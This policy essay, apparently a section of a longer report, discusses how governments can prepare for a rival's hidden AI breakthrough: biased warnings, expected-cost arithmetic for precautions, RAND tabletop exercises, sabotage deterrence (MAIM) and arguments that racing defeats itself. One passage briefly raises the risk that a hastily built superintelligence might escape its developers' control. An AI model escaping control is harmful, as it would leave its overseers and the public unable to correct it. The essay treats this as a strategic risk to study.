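Many of the people who warn about Chinese AI have money or policy at stake. In May 2026 Wired reported that Build American AI was paying social media influencers about $5,000 a video to promote American AI and describe China's as a threat. The group has links to a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm of Marc Andreessen, who had compared R1 with Sputnik.

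This account of Wired's findings comes from *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, which has its own motive as part of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. The article uses the story to portray American concern in general as manufactured, including the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment and CAISI's tests. The payments are a good reason to distrust the videos, but they are not evidence against the tests.

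David Sacks, who used K3 to argue against regulation, is an AI investor as well as a White House adviser. He told Axios that the United States would win if it kept to President Trump's policies. He treats both an American lead and a Chinese advance as reasons for the same policy, so his recommendation gives little indication of which is happening. Anthropic has interests on the other side of that debate. Five weeks before K3, it proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks accuses companies that favour such controls of seeking rules that suit themselves, though Anthropic's proposal would bind Anthropic too.

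Reassurance can be self-interested as well. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in 2025 that "American AI dominates", he was praising the results of a policy that his own department helps to run. Usher's think tank had been campaigning for more techno-economic intelligence before R1, and the shock of R1's release strengthened its case. These interests don't make any of their claims wrong, but officials should give more weight to claims they can check and to admissions that go against the speaker's interests, such as Moonshot's statement that K3 trailed two American models.

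In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said it was "quite possible" that China privately had "really, really good" AI. He may be right, but the article gives no evidence. An intelligence agency could still investigate his suspicion by checking, for example, whether any Chinese laboratory is using far more compute than its public products require.

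## How should a state prepare when warning may fail?

A government has to decide how much to prepare for a rival's secret AI breakthrough without knowing whether one is coming. Defence planners faced this problem long before AI, and they often respond with capabilities-based planning, which means preparing for what a rival could do, whatever its stated intentions.

### Why planners look at capabilities

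Intentions are hard to know because they exist in a few people's heads and can change overnight. When Sadat decided in October 1972 to fight a limited war, the Egyptian army looked the same the next morning. Capabilities seem steadier, since a navy needs years to build a fleet and foreign analysts can count the ships in the meantime.

This argument is weaker for AI, because a rival's capability is also uncertain and can change within months. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. The estimates fell to months after R1, and in July 2026 the lead seemed to shrink to weeks. But Epoch AI's index put K3 more than four months behind, so analysts disagreed even about the size of the lead at that time. Planners can still set rough limits on a rival's likely capability using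 things that change more slowly, such as its supply of advanced chips. But better methods raise those limits, so a plan for AI needs review every few months.

Critics object that capabilities-based planning easily becomes planning for the worst case, as it did during the missile-gap scare. No state can prepare for everything a rival could do. The rival may also plan this way. If its planners look only at what new American systems could do, they will put little weight on assurances that the systems are defensive, and each side's preparations will give the other a reason to continue its own.

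Listing a rival's possible capabilities is a good way to identify dangers, but to decide how much to spend on each, a government also needs some idea of how likely it is and how the rival would react to a precaution.

### When a precaution pays

Suppose that a rival's breakthrough would cost a state 100 units of harm, and that a precaution costs 2 units and would halve the harm. If the chance of the breakthrough is p, the expected cost is 100p without the precaution and 2 + 50p with it. The precaution pays if:

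100p > 2 + 50p, so p > 4%

Now suppose that the rival sees the precaution and races harder, which raises the chance of a breakthrough by three percentage points. The expected cost with the precaution becomes 2 + 50(p + 0.03), or 3.5 + 50p, so the precaution is worthwhile only if p is above 7%. If p is 5%, the precaution would be worthwhile only if the rival ignored it.

The same calculation works for other kinds of precaution. All the figures in the table are invented, and each precaution halves the harm.

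| Precaution | Cost | Change in the chance of a breakthrough | Pays if the original chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival does not react | 2 | None | 4% |
| Rival races harder | 2 | Up 3 points | 7% |
| Rival sees less to gain and eases off | 2 | Down 1 point | 3% |
| Expensive crash programme that alarms the rival | 10 | Up 10 points | 30% |

Nobody knows the chance of a decisive Chinese breakthrough, but officials can act without agreeing on it. An official who puts it at 5% and another who puts it at 25% should both want the precaution that provokes no reaction and reject the crash programme. Precautions also have diminishing returns. If a second one also costs 2 units and halves the harm remaining after the first, it prevents only 25 units of harm and is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakthrough is above 8%.

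The rival's reaction is the hardest factor to estimate, and governments can easily overlook it because it appears in no budget. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make it central to their case in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that a state's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to race, so the state should not treat their behaviour as fixed.

### Sorting the measures

The table below sorts eight measures by how a rival would probably react. The expected reactions are judgements, because no government has tried most of the measures long enough to show how rivals respond.

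| Measure | Use if a breakthrough comes without warning | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Removes flaws before an attacker's AI finds them | Little |
| Protection of model weights | Stops a rival from catching up by theft | Little |
| Testing capacity | Shows sooner what a new model can do | Little |
| Rehearsed response plans | Save time in deciding who does what | Little |
| Crisis channels | Let leaders ask about an alarming event before acting | Possibly reassuring |
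| Crash programme | Might restore a lost lead | Speeds up its own programme |
| Tighter chip denial | Might slow the rival's next model | Builds up its own chip industry, retaliates |
| Threats of sabotage | Might halt a dangerous project | Hides its data centres, prepares to strike back |

Several RAND studies favour measures of the first kind. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, recommend more wargames, more AI experts in government, stronger infrastructure and careful use of AI in cyber defence. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be central to a competitive national AI strategy. Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it. It calls for making the US AI industry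 harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. These measures also help against criminals and accidents, so the money is not wasted if no rival makes a breakthrough.

Defensive measures can still alarm a rival, as Mythos Preview alarmed China's minister of state security. Defenders and attackers can use the same tool to find flaws, and outsiders cannot tell which use its owner intends.

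Measures that provoke a rival may sometimes be justified, because a high enough chance of a breakthrough would outweigh the rival's reaction. But that reaction may extend beyond AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

### Deciding in advance who does what

Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend writing and rehearsing a response plan for each field where a surprise is possible. Their example is a quantum computer that can break today's encryption. Specialists widely expect one eventually, so agencies could work out now which old secrets it would expose and how to respond. The written plan may prove useless, but the officials who rehearsed it will know what resources they have and which decisions come first. A plan should also settle who will speak to the public, since people in a crisis struggle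 to know whom to trust.

They also propose a devil's advocate for policymakers. This advocate would ask what the government will do if the agencies' forecast is wrong. Israel's experience in 2023 is a reason to doubt devil's advocate offices, but this one would not dispute the forecast itself. Officials could answer the question without giving up their forecast, and at a minimum they would have to produce a contingency plan.

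Inquiries after a surprise usually ask why nobody gave warning, which lets policymakers escape criticism for their own inaction. Langan Riekhof and Lin's third proposal is that inquiries should also ask why there was no contingency plan and what harm its absence caused. The Israeli army had no plan for a late warning in 1973, which is a good example of the problem.

### How armies have recovered

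In *On Flexibility* (2011), the Israeli general and military historian Meir Finkel studied armies that met unexpected weapons, and argued that armies should rely less on predicting such weapons and more on being able to adapt to them quickly. In July 1943 British bombers blinded German radar over Hamburg with clouds of metal foil. The German air force sent up fighters whose pilots hunted by sight, and within months it had a new airborne radar that the foil did not jam. In 1973 Egyptian infantry destroyed many Israeli tanks with guided missiles. Israeli crews soon learned to watch for launches and dodge, while artillery and infantry fired on the men guiding the missiles.

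Finkel traced fast recovery to doctrine that allows for more than one way of fighting, a variety of units and equipment, commanders used to improvising, and quick sharing of lessons. He also studied armies that recovered slowly or not at all, such as the French in 1940, so his conclusions do not rest only on successes. A government could apply them to AI by not depending on a single developer or method of defence. The comparison is limited, however, because the armies that recovered survived the first blow and so had time to learn, while the breakthroughs that most worry Hendrycks and his co-authors would leave no such time.

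Bar credits Israel's quick recovery in 1973 to its knowledge of the enemy, and sees the same pattern after October 2023. Israel quickly took the offensive against Hamas and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, because it had detailed intelligence on both. It took much longer to deal with the Houthis in Yemen, whom it had hardly studied. Likewise, an intelligence agency that already employs people who know China's smaller laboratories and less fashionable lines of research would recover sooner from a surprise breakthrough there.

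### What players do in a simulated crisis

RAND has tested how officials might react to an AI surprise in a series of tabletop exercises called Day After AGI. In each two-hour session, players discuss a crisis and recommend a response. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions on nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND has since run hundreds of sessions, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

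*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a rival's breakthrough. Players advised the president in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

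Players had to judge whether both claims were technically believable before they could choose a response. They often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some options involved giving companies access to classified data. They disagreed about China. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted to act aggressively and bypass normal government procedures to move quickly, while those more worried about the safety of AI itself were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

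Players who received the same briefing gave opposite advice, partly because they disagreed about how much being first would matter. A government could study that question before a crisis, and the answer might be more useful than another week of warning. The players wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly.

Other exercises exposed different gaps:

- **Unknown attacker.** Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran four sessions in which the response depended heavily on whom the players held responsible. Players wanted faster analysis and a response plan already in place.
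- **Biological threats.** Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, drew on ten sessions with 119 participants. They propose better disease surveillance and monitoring of how dangerous AI capabilities spread, with playbooks for using both.
- **Reliance on developers.** Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet members at each of three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials depended on whatever AI developers chose to tell them.
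- **Legislators.** CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise on AI-enabled cyberattacks with members of two committees of the House of Representatives. Including them makes sense, because Congress votes the money for any response.

These exercises are good at revealing decisions that nobody has prepared for. They are weaker evidence of what leaders would do, because the players face no real consequences and the designers choose the crisis. An exercise about a Chinese rush to build AGI cannot show how likely such a rush is.

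### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state that thinks a rival's breakthrough would be decisive may prefer to prevent it rather than prepare to withstand it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to gain a strategic monopoly through AI, with methods ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. If every state knows this, none should make the attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering nuclear retaliation.

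*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that such a balance could arise by default, but holds that it would be stable only if each side could see and damage the other's AI projects.

Critics doubt that threatening sabotage would reliably deter a rival's AI project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious moment to strike, because progress comes in many small steps and intelligence about it is uncertain. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with nuclear war, where the attack itself is a clear red line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds that the scheme in its present form does not meet the usual conditions for stable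 deterrence.

Mazarr's most damaging point is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after being hit, so neither had to rush to attack. Under MAIM, each government threatens to strike first and would be watching the other for a danger it might easily misjudge.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think threats of sabotage are likely anyway, and that the right measures could make them more stable. The game-theory model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives them some support, since mutual sabotage is its dominant outcome, though pre-emption makes matters worse. Their reply is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM is dangerous,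 because the danger may exist whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as policy, but it does not address the charge that the threat is not credible.

Deterrence by sabotage is also a poor safeguard against a hidden breakthrough, because a state cannot sabotage a project it has not noticed. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that if AI improved rapidly over months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond to an American project. It acknowledges that a large advance in methods might catch China by surprise, but considers this unlikely because progress has been steady so far. The same reasoning would apply to the United States watching China.

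Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, depends less on spotting the critical moment. The two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI industries, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and above all make their societies and AI systems hard to cripple. He assumes that powerful AI will arrive gradually and unevenly, and accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change his analysis. His plan also calls for hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry to protect them, which conflicts with mutual monitoring because it would make it harder for each country to see that the other is doing nothing alarming.

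### Does racing defeat itself?

Instead of trying to stop a rival, a state could try to be the first to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build ASI is self-defeating, even if supporters of the race are right about the stakes. They start by granting that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this.

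If ASI could overcome nuclear deterrence, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished. If Chinese spies could steal the research, the United States would gain no lead, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack. If the project survived, its developers would have to control a system stronger than any army, which they had built in a hurry. If they succeeded, a handful of people would hold enough power to overthrow American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

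Supporters of racing often call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. The table gives one state's payoff in each case. The first set of numbers comes from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account of the pro-racing view, and the second from Katzke and Futerman. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters much.

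| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. With the trust-dilemma numbers, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if:

10q > 1 + q, so q > 1/9, or about 11%

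A state would therefore need only a little trust in its rival before holding back. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, it would need to think the rival more likely than not to hold back too, and if racing alone were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The dispute is therefore mainly about how bad winning the race would be. RAND reports that its game-theory study found that a prisoner's dilemma could arise between the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds the size of the leader's advantage to the model, because a leader can pause without falling behind, while a state that is behind is tempted to cut corners on safety.

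*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a different objection, that the fear of disaster may not restrain racers at all. In a nuclear crisis, a government that waits can avoid the war. The smallest prize that would justify a first strike is:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is what the attacker loses by attacking, apart from retaliation. If π is 0.9, I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth about 122 to justify a strike. Doubling D raises that to about 233, so more destructive weapons make both sides more cautious. In an AI race, however, a disaster caused by the rival's system would harm a state that waited as much as one that raced, so the damage doesn't affect the choice between waiting and racing.

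This conclusion holds only if waiting does not make a disaster less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it can, because one state's restraint can encourage the other's. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent certain to race, but consider such certainty implausible.

Encouraging restraint requires some way of showing it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that signals how it would use a decisive advantage, and a rival that then chooses whether to start a preventive war. The rival cannot see the leader's intentions. A promise that the leader could break without penalty should not persuade the rival, because an aggressive leader would make the same promise.

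Katzke and Futerman are more confident in verification. They expect an ASI project to need huge data centres that satellites can see, and to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. The second expectation looks doubtful, because commercial developers train the strongest known models for paying customers. Katzke and Futerman also concede that better methods, or training spread over many sites, could make an agreement harder to check. A secret advance in methods would therefore weaken verification and sabotage for the same reason, but cyber defences and rehearsed plans would still be in place when the secret came out.
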